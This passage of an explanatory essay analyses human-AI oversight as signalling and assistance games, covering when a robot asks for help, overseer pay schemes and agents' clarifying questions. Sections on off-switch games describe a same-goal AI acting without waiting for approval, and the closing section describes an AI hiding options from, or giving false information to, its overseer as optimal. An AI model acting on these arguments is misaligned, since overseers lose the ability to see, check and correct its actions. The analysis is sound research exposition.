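Because the robot and the overseer share a payoff, the intuitive criterion gives her good reason to believe a deliberate request, even if nobody has explained the rule. Asking at a sound shelf would lose the team 100 if she trusted the robot and 530 if she stopped the grasp, so only a robot at a damaged shelf could expect to gain by asking.

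The request doesn't have to be very reliable to change her decision, because she is so close to her threshold. She should stop the grasp if the robot asks at least 1.2 times as often about damaged shelves as about sound ones. The team benefits only if the requests are more accurate than that, because every false alarm lowers the team's payoff by 100 and may stop a good grasp. If the robot always asks about damaged shelves, the average gain is 96 − 220.5s, where s is the share of sound shelves that it also asks about. The gain stays positive until s reaches about 44 percent.

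If the robot asks about every shelf, its requests carry no information. The operator keeps her initial belief and lets the grasp go ahead, and the team loses 100 each time. Tong therefore suggests designing interfaces that keep requests scarce.

Language models may be less dependable than this robot. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that an AI's output can look competent and trustworthy without being accurate, which leaves the human to check it. A coding agent might ask about harmless changes because it is imitating how careful assistants talk, or call a change safe without examining it. The argument from shared incentives assumes that the AI asks because of what it found. A developer can test that assumption by planting known faults in some changes and comparing how often the agent asks about those changes and about sound ones.

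### Learning from outcomes

If the operator keeps ignoring requests, she may still learn from what happens. Tong analyses repeated rounds in which the hidden fact stays the same, as it would if the robot's fast grasps were always dangerous in this warehouse. (If every shelf had its own bracket, one accident would tell her much less about the next shelf.)

Tong measures her progress in log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which change by a fixed amount for each kind of outcome. Let L be the distance between her current log-odds and her threshold, η the average change per round if the proposal is harmful, and M the largest increase that a single outcome can produce. The expected number of rounds before she crosses the threshold is then between

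L/η and (L + M)/η.

Suppose the executive gets a login alert on 20 percent of days if the restructured system has the bug and on 10 percent if it doesn't. With the same starting belief and threshold as the operator, L is about 0.18, η is 0.044 and M is 0.69. The executive therefore needs between 4 and 20 days on average to become suspicious enough to act. If the bug loses 840 a day, the total loss over that time is roughly 3,400 to 16,500.

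The bounds don't apply to the warehouse, because a toppled stack is impossible with a sound shelf and would immediately prove the shelf unsound. The operator needs only one grasp to learn. Even the mildest outcome, a normal pick with instability later, is twice as likely if the grasp is dangerous, and would raise her belief that it is dangerous from 30 to 46 percent. But that grasp loses 840 on average, and learning this way is a poor plan where the first accident could be irreversible.

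### Paying to ask before anyone listens

The robot can also ask even though it expects her to ignore the first request. Tong assumes that she decides whether to oversee before she considers the request, so a request affects only what she does from the next round on. In the first round, the team loses 100 and the dangerous grasp still goes ahead. After that she knows about the danger and, if she is cautious, stops the grasp every time.

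Suppose later rounds count for less, with a discount factor of γ. A robot that knows the grasp is dangerous and asks in every round then does better than one that always plays if

b > 100/(840γ).

With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13, slightly above the 0.12 that applies if she responds at once. At b = 0.5, the total discounted gain from asking is (0.9 × 0.5 × 840 − 100)/0.1 = 2,780.

That comparison makes asking look better than it is, because a robot that always plays never uses what the operator learns from accidents. Tong leaves open whether it is better to ask at once or to wait until outcomes have changed the operator's mind. In the warehouse, waiting is better by exactly 100. One grasp is enough to make the operator step in when asked, and because her response is delayed, a request in the first round wouldn't have prevented that grasp. For the executive with rare login alerts,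 asking at once is much better if b is 0.5, since it replaces at least four bad days on average with one.

In either case, the first harmful grasp happens only because the operator reacts late. If the interface showed her the request before she decided, and she knew what it meant, she could stop that grasp too.

### What her answer tells the AI

In this game the AI sends the signal and the overseer responds. Her response is also the main way the AI learns her payoffs. When she understands a request, she stops the grasp if she is cautious and lets it continue if she is hurried. If she understands and lets it continue, the robot learns that she is hurried and can stop interrupting her.

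This makes a first request worth more than its effect on one grasp. Suppose she responds at once, the danger persists and γ is 0.9. If she is cautious, the first request saves 840, and each later one saves 740 after its own cost. The discounted total is 840 + 9 × 740 = 7,500, while the first request costs 100. The robot should therefore ask once if the chance that she is cautious exceeds about 1.3 percent, compared with about 12 percent for a single grasp. Tong's fixed policy doesn't adapt in this way, so it keeps asking hurried operators forever.

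An operator who always trusts because she ignores the robot's requests gives it no information about her payoffs, so the robot should keep its belief at 0.5. If it wrongly assumes she understood the requests, it will conclude that she doesn't mind the danger, and it will stop asking.

So an operator should answer requests carefully even when the decision seems unimportant. A designer should let her explain why she allowed an action, because "I don't mind this risk" and "I didn't see a risk" lead to the same action but should have opposite effects on how often the robot asks.

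### When an AI with the same goal should defer less

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, examines whether an AI should always ask before acting. The AI can act, shut itself off, or wait for a human, who then allows or stops the action. Waiting carries no penalty. In the original off-switch game, the human knew everything relevant, and an AI with the same goal could always wait without doing worse. When both sides have private information, however, even the best pair of policies for the human and the AI may have the AI act without waiting.

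The first example is a request to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human can't tell which code it has. She stops it on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and allows it on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But if the AI runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI accepts a small loss on version 2.0 to keep the human from stopping old code that works on version 1.0.

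The overseer can also learn something when the AI waits, provided it doesn't always wait. In this case, she can infer that it has new code. The warehouse robot would face the same choice even if requests carried no penalty. A cautious operator would get 49 if the robot asked about every shelf and 301 if it asked only about damaged ones.

If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always wait, and if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to. Between these extremes, giving the human more information doesn't necessarily make the AI defer more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the human sees only the first digit. If she sees the full version number, the AI does best by running one of its two kinds of code without waiting. The payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because her extra knowledge allows a better division of labour, in which she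 makes fewer of the decisions.

Taking information away from the AI can also make it defer less, so it isn't a reliable way to make an AI more deferential. In another example, an AI offers to fix a person's code, which has few, some or many bugs. Letting it try is worthwhile unless the person is an expert and the code has few or some bugs. An AI that can tell all three levels apart waits when there are few or some bugs and acts only when there are many. An AI that can't tell some from many acts in both of those cases.

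### What a few words change

The AI could also tell the human what it knows. In the file example, suppose it can send one word, "old" or "new", before the human decides. The AI can then always wait, and the human allows the code only when it matches her version. The payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the most anyone could get with full information. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if the AI has a separate message for everything it might observe, always waiting is as good as any other policy. If the human has a separate message for everything she might observe, the AI never needs to wait.

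With too few messages, the effect on deference can reverse. Suppose an agent has one of three scripts, written for database X, for database Y or for general use. The engineer knows whether the server runs X, Y or an older database Z, or is only a test server. All twelve combinations of script and server are equally likely.

| Server | Script for X | Script for Y | General script |
|---|---|---|---|
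| X | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Y | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Z | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Test | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With no messages, the best agent always waits. The engineer allows scripts only on the test server, and the average payoff is 5. If the agent can send one of two messages, it does best to use them to tell the X and Y scripts apart, but that leaves none for the general script. If the agent waits with the general script, it has to reuse one of those messages, and the engineer can't safely allow a script with that message on a Z server. Running the general script without waiting is slightly better, with an average payoff of 6.58 instead of 6.50. With a third message, the agent can always wait again, and the payoff rises to 6.92.

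Adding one message has made the agent bypass the engineer in a third of cases, even though they share the same goals and the payoff has improved. (In the corresponding example in the full version of the paper, always waiting does just as well after the extra message, but small changes to the payoffs break the tie.) Better communication never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, so a company has no reason to restrict it. But the company shouldn't judge a new message channel by whether the agent asks more often.

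### An overseer who ignores why the AI waited

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who, much like Tong's myopic operator, decides only from her own observation and ignores the fact that the AI chose to wait. They regard this as a more realistic model of people. The AI's best response to her is also easy to compute, whereas finding the best pair of policies in these games is NP-hard.

A team with such a human can do worse when she has more information, but it never does worse when the AI has more. In this example, the AI sees the column, all six cells are equally likely, and stopping the action is worth 0.

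| Human's situation | AI sees A | AI sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the overseer knows which of the three situations she is in, she allows the action only in situation 1, because the average payoff in situation 2 is −0.5. The AI always waits, and the payoff is 1/3. If she can tell only whether she is in situation 3, she allows the action in situations 1 and 2, where the average payoff across both is +0.25. The AI then shuts itself off when it sees B and waits when it sees A, and the payoff rises to 1/2.

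An overseer who understood the AI's policy could get 1/2 even with full knowledge of her own situation. If the AI shuts itself off whenever it sees B, a request to proceed means that it has seen A, so the action is worth +2 in situation 2 and she could allow it there. If she ignores what the request reveals, the AI has a reason to prefer that she sees less, even though they want the same outcome.

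The games assume that the payoff function captures everything the human cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that it may not, and a company might then want the AI to wait more often than the best pair of policies requires. In the file example, if the AI can't explain itself, a rule that it must always wait lowers the expected payoff from 1.75 to 1. If the AI can send one word, "old" or "new", the human can make every decision and the team still gets 2.

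## What legible action costs the overseer, and when to tell the AI instead

Like the AI in the file example, an overseer can often say what she means. Before she gives up anything on a case to make her actions clearer to the AI, she should work out what would be lost, who would lose it, and whether she could tell the AI instead.

### Four costs

A legible action can cost her in four ways:

- a worse result on the case in hand;
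- her time and attention;
- the risk that the AI misreads her;
- blame, if the decision looks wrong to someone who sees it by itself.

Legible action can take the overseer extra time or produce a less valuable result, but it doesn't always do both. The engineer's rewrite takes most of an hour but gives customers the same correct bills as a patch. The human who makes one paperclip and one staple when staples are worth slightly more spends no extra time, but her items are worth less than two staples.

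If the AI misreads the overseer's signal, the team can end up worse off than if she had sent none. For example, an AI that sees her rewrite its code might conclude that she disliked how it handled dates, and start changing date code that works.

The engineer who votes before her agent risks being blamed for her rejections. She raised her threshold from −0.35 to 0.01 to help the agent, so she rejects some changes she would accept if she were deciding alone. With the same fault rate and noise as before, 55 percent of the extra changes she rejects are sound. A manager who audited those rejections would find her wrong more often than right, even though her policy reduces the team's errors. If she records her reason at the time, her decisions are easier to defend and the agent is less likely to misread them.

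### Her share of the cost and of the gain

In the two-type example, a type A overseer gives up 2 so that the AI can gain 10. Suppose she bears the whole cost herself but receives only a share s of the gain. If the AI understands her, she deviates only if

10s > 2, so s has to be above 0.2.

The team gains 8 from each deviation, whatever her share s is. At s = 0.15 she would lose 0.5 by deviating, so she pools, and the team earns 8 on average instead of 10.4. The company can raise her share or compensate her for the hour of rewriting, for example by counting it as finished work. If it compensates her fully, any positive share is enough. She needs a larger share if the AI might misread her or if she fears blame. If the AI understands her 80 percent of the time and she expects blame as bad as losing another 1, s has to be above 3/8.

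Her incentives can also lead her to deviate when she shouldn't. Suppose the signal causes a loss of 12, half of which falls on someone outside the team, and a gain of 10, all of which goes to her. She loses 6 and gains 10, so she deviates, although the total falls by 2.

An overseer who chooses an action to teach the AI may harm the person whose case she is deciding. Suppose a caseworker and an AI handle disability benefit claims, and she refuses a borderline claim she would otherwise approve, to teach the AI to look harder at a certain kind of medical letter. The claimant loses the money and gets nothing from the AI's better decisions on other people's claims. Expected payoff adds up gains and losses across claimants, so it can rise even when she wrongs one of them.

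*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* models how to share liability when someone uses an AI's prediction, chooses how hard to investigate, and the result harms an outsider. A caseworker who made a worse decision to send the AI a signal would be harder to defend than one who investigated lazily, because she knew that another decision was better for the claimant. When the stakes are high, an overseer should decide each case as well as she can for the person concerned and inform the AI in other ways, such as by choosing between equally good options, spending more of her own time, or writing down her reasons.

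### Many later cases, and cheap ones to signal in

The gain of 10 might consist of 0.5 on each of the next 20 cases. An engineer who expects to change projects after four of them has a share of exactly 0.2, so she has no reason to signal. The lesson can also stop being useful if the company lifts the ban or replaces the agent with a model that never saw her corrections. If the lesson stays useful from each case to the next with probability δ, it is worth 0.5/(1 − δ) in total. That is 10 if δ is 95 percent but only 2 if δ is 75 percent, which just equals what she loses by signaling.

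The overseer's loss from signaling depends on the current case, while her gain depends on later ones. In a case worth a tenth as much, the alternative action might lose 0.2 instead of 2 and teach the AI the same thing. If such a case is coming soon, it makes sense for her to wait for it. Waiting saves 1.8 but loses 0.5 for every case the AI handles without the lesson, so she should wait for three cases at most.

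But the less reward an overseer gives up by deviating, the more the deviation looks like a mistake. Suppose type A always takes the alternative and type B takes it only by mistake, with Boltzmann noise and a rationality coefficient of 1. The AI starts with a 30 percent probability that the overseer is type A and changes its response if that probability passes 50 percent.

| Signal | Total cost | AI's belief in type A afterwards |
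|---|---|---|
| One deviation that costs 2 | 2.0 | 78% |
| One deviation that costs 0.2 | 0.2 | 49% |
| Two deviations that cost 0.2 each | 0.4 | 68% |
| Three deviations that cost 0.2 each | 0.6 | 82% |

One signal in a small case narrowly fails to persuade the AI, but three such signals persuade it more than one in an important case does, and the overseer gives up less than a third as much. An overseer with many small cases should therefore signal repeatedly in those and not in the important ones.

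### Paying the overseer to pay attention

So far, the overseer has known what she wanted to convey. When the AI is reliable, though, she may not check its work closely enough to know what to convey. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call the result the human-AI contracting paradox: the fewer errors an AI makes, the more a company has to pay people to check its work.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The AI makes an error with probability p. An overseer who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability q(e), and the effort costs her c(e). The company can't see her effort, so suppose it pays her R for each correct final output. Take q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, as the paper's experiments do. Her expected pay minus the cost of her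 effort is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2,

which is highest when e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, the company has to set R at 0.8/p.

| AI's error rate | Pay for each correct output | Expected pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7.84 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.84 |

The effort costs her only 0.32 in every row. Pay has to rise because her attention matters only when the AI is wrong, and the company can't tell her good work from the AI's. Yin and colleagues prove that if she doesn't mind risk, any payment linear in the number of correct outputs has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For more elaborate payments based only on correctness, the minimum the paper proves still grows, but much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. Both results assume that pay can't go below zero, so the company can't fine her for errors she misses.

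A company that keeps the AI's original output could instead pay the overseer only for errors she corrects, though the theorems don't cover this scheme. If she doesn't mind risk, the expected pay is 0.64 per task. But at an error rate of 0.1 percent, she would earn a bonus of 800 about once in 1,250 tasks, and few people would stay attentive for such a rare reward.

In the paper's solution, the company plants errors in the AI's output in a small share of tasks and pays the overseer a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5 percent of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 16, she again chooses an effort of 0.8 and earns 0.64 per task on average, however reliable the AI is. This works only if she can't recognize the planted errors without checking the work. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past.

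Some experimental evidence suggests that people pay less attention as AI looks more reliable. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking study in which people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that joint results improved when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgment should add most, but the bonuses also raised people's cognitive load, and people finished fewer tasks.

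According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's magazine, companies facing the paradox may delay better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Oversight also gets easier, according to the magazine, if the AI fails in predictable places, because people then know where to look.

Inattention is an incentive problem, and paying the overseer differently can solve it. The engineer who always patches is attentive and shares the team's goal, but still leaves the team at 6. The two problems interact because the pay scheme also affects how much an overseer loses when an auditor marks a legible decision as wrong. If the company pays 80 for each correct output, she loses 80. If it uses planted errors with a bonus of 16, her expected loss is only 0.8, because there is a 5 percent chance that she was looking at a planted error. This gives a company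 that wants her to be attentive and act legibly another reason to avoid paying by accuracy.

### Why not simply tell the AI?

The strongest objection to signalling by action is that the overseer could tell the AI what she knows. The objection is correct if messages are free, complete and truthful. Suppose she can say "type A" or "type B" before the AI responds. The AI then always matches her type, whatever action she takes, so her action no longer has to inform it. She takes the usual action and the team earns the full 11.

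*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, proves a general version of this. If the human and the AI can each send the other everything they observe, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the human takes the action with the best immediate reward whenever her choice otherwise affects only what the AI sees.

Real messages take time, though, which lowers the team's payoff by some amount m. If type A writes a message and type B stays silent, the team gains 0.3 × (10 − m) compared with pooling. This is the earlier formula p(g − c) with m in place of c, so a message is another legible action, and m is usually small. The engineer can type "the company has banned outside libraries" in a few seconds.

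Telling the AI isn't always better than acting legibly. Suppose the overseer is type A. A message that costs 0.5 and that the AI applies correctly 70 percent of the time gains the team 6.5, while an action that costs 2 and that the AI understands 95 percent of the time gains 7.5. Numbers like these are plausible when the overseer knows something she can't easily put into words, such as which changes feel risky to an experienced engineer.

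Some interfaces, like the one in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, don't let the overseer send a message. People who train a language model by choosing the better of two answers are almost as limited. Each choice conveys at most one bit of information, so they need at least ten choices to pick out one rule from 1,000. If they had a text box, they could state the rule instead.

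Truthful reporting is guaranteed only when everyone shares the same payoff. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two regional managers who each know whether local conditions call for more activity or less. Each also privately wants a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. An AI gives them the company's forecast, collects their reports and passes them on unchanged. As long as both kinds of manager agree with the company on the direction, they can credibly report local conditions. But if the forecast is high enough, a manager with a moderate preference gains by claiming a stronger one, because the other manager will adjust to match.

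An engineer who dislikes a library could similarly tell the agent, falsely, that the company has banned it. It can help to ask for the facts before revealing how they will be used. Sinchaisri and Wang find that waiting to release the forecast until managers have reported can preserve honest factual reports that an earlier release would prevent.

### The most a message can be worth

Marschak and Radner measured the value of information to a team as the team's highest expected payoff with the information minus its highest expected payoff without it. That limits what any message is worth, and the limit depends on what the team does without the message. In the two-type example, a message that reveals the overseer's type is worth at most 11 − 8 = 3 to a team that pools. If she already signals her type by her action and the AI understands, a message adds at most 0.6. In the library case, the figures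 are 4 and 0.8.

The same calculation gives an AI a rule for when to ask. If it believes she is type A with probability b, an answer is worth

10 × min(b, 1 − b),

because that is what it expects to lose by acting on its best guess. At b = 0.3 this is 3, and at b = 0.05 it is 0.5. If each question costs the team 1, the AI should ask only when b is between 0.1 and 0.9. Overman and Bayati include a cost of this kind in one version of their oversight game, which the human pays for being asked, even if she doesn't look.

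The rule fails when the AI is confident and wrong. An AI that is 95 percent sure the overseer is type B won't ask. If she is type A, she has to speak up without being asked, which she can do only if she can tell what the AI believes.

### How well AIs ask

Researchers first used small simulated worlds to study assistants that ask questions. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) argued for treating questions as ordinary actions within an assistance game, so that the assistant can weigh a question against its other options instead of finishing all its learning before it starts work. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained pairs of neural networks in which only one reliably knew the goal, then tested the trained assistants with ten people. People scored significantly higher with an assistant than alone, but 12 percent of the time the assistant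 settled on the wrong object and collected it throughout the game.

Language models can ask questions in plain words, so the difficulty now is mostly knowing when to ask and what to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that AI agents could usually complete and deleted information from the instructions, which a simulated user would supply if the agent asked. On 100 tasks that required various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100 percent with the full instructions to 47 percent without questions, and recovered to 78 percent with them. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions.

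When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points on a measure of partial progress. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The additional 142 questions therefore added less than half as many points each, on average, as the first 124. Whether they were worth asking depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which the study doesn't measure.

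Timing also matters, since an answer can't improve work the agent has already finished. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing information at fixed points in the agent's work. The table shows success rates on the tool-use tasks, again counting the best of three attempts.

| When the information arrives | Goal was unclear | Data source was missing |
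|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Clarifying the goal 30 percent of the way through a task gives only about a quarter of the benefit of clarifying it at 10 percent. The samples are small, with at most 28 combinations of model and task for each figure. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but its code repair results contradict this. In those tests, supplying a missing rule or limit raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68 even 90 percent of the way through. A library ban is such a rule, so the engineer should mention it even if she remembers late.

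When the agents could choose whether and when to ask about the goal, none asked at a good time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but an overseer who waits for the agent to ask may end up answering too late to help.

Other work also finds that models ask too little or too much. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews studies of models that asked too little, including one where agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models they had only prompted to ask either asked every time or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which approximates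 the value of the information. It separately rewards the model for asking only when the request is ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly has the agent ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal.

Even a well-timed question doesn't help if the overseer can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete software requests to study which information matters and which questions users can answer. According to the paper, irrelevant answers can cancel out the benefit of extra questions by cluttering what the agent has to read.

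### Written reasons and labelled examples

A written reason can work even if the AI doesn't know what it is missing. It can also specify where it applies. "No outside libraries in anything that handles payments" gives the agent more information than a rewrite could, because the agent can't tell from a rewrite alone whether the problem was this library, all libraries or the date code. But the overseer has to know her reason and guess which of the many things she knows are new to the AI.

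If the overseer can't state her reason, she can teach the AI with past or invented cases that she labels as lessons. Nobody's benefit claim depends on these cases, and no auditor will mistake them for real decisions. The label also makes clear that her choices are meant to teach, so the AI doesn't have to guess whether to interpret them literally or pragmatically. The examples still take time to make, and the AI may generalize badly from them. The value of information limits how much time is worth spending on them.

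The engineer should write down the reason for the library ban. A dozen labelled changes would probably teach the agent more about which changes she considers risky than a paragraph would, and do less harm than altering a dozen real decisions to teach it. The agent's questions are most useful for details she wouldn't think to mention. Altering a real decision makes sense mainly when the interface allows no other way to inform the agent, or when the decision matters so little that a worse choice is a smaller loss than the time spent writing a note.

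### Why an aligned assistant might hide things

The AI can also choose whether to communicate through words or actions, and one action it can take is to change what the overseer sees. Emmons and colleagues show that even an AI that shares the overseer's goals exactly can have reasons to hide information from her.

In one example, a person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips. The AI knows which versions work with her other software and she doesn't, but it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. If five are available and two work, a random pick from the full list succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the AI removes the other three, any version she picks will work. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the AI hides something.

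If the overseer knows the AI's policy, this doesn't conflict with the rule that more information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because the shorter list then tells her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI hides no information in this stricter sense, which takes its whole policy into account. They also prove that the AI never needs to remove anything if it has no private information or can freely tell her what it knows.

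In a second example, the AI has a reason to give a person false information. She picks one of two computers for a job, and the AI will later have to pick for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer specializes in graphics processing, but neither of today's computers does, so her choice won't show which kind she prefers. The AI can learn her preference by making one of them look like a graphics machine. It doesn't need to do this if she tells it what she prefers, or if the two have a convention for encoding her preference in an otherwise minor choice. Telling the AI therefore saves her a legible action and also removes a reason for the AI to mislead her.

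The AI may also hide detail because the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. From a long manual, she can learn which setting is right and what it is worth. From a short summary, she can learn only which is right, so she values it at the average, 4. If she makes Boltzmann mistakes with a coefficient of 1, she picks the wrong setting 1.8 percent of the time with the summary and gets an average of 3.93. With the manual, she is wrong 13.5 percent of the time and gets an average of 3.86, because she makes more mistakes when only 1 is at stake. The AI therefore does slightly better by giving her the summary. This result relies heavily on the Boltzmann model, in which her mistakes depend only on the stakes and not on the manual's length.

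Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, where the human and the AI each knew something different about the products' quality. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding four wasted what she knew. An AI with no private information about the products did best by hiding none.

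An overseer can't easily distinguish an AI that hides things for her benefit from one that hides them for some other reason, since both show her a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. In the CUDA example, the AI could show all five versions and mark the three that won't work, so she would have all the information in the shorter list and could check the marked versions herself.
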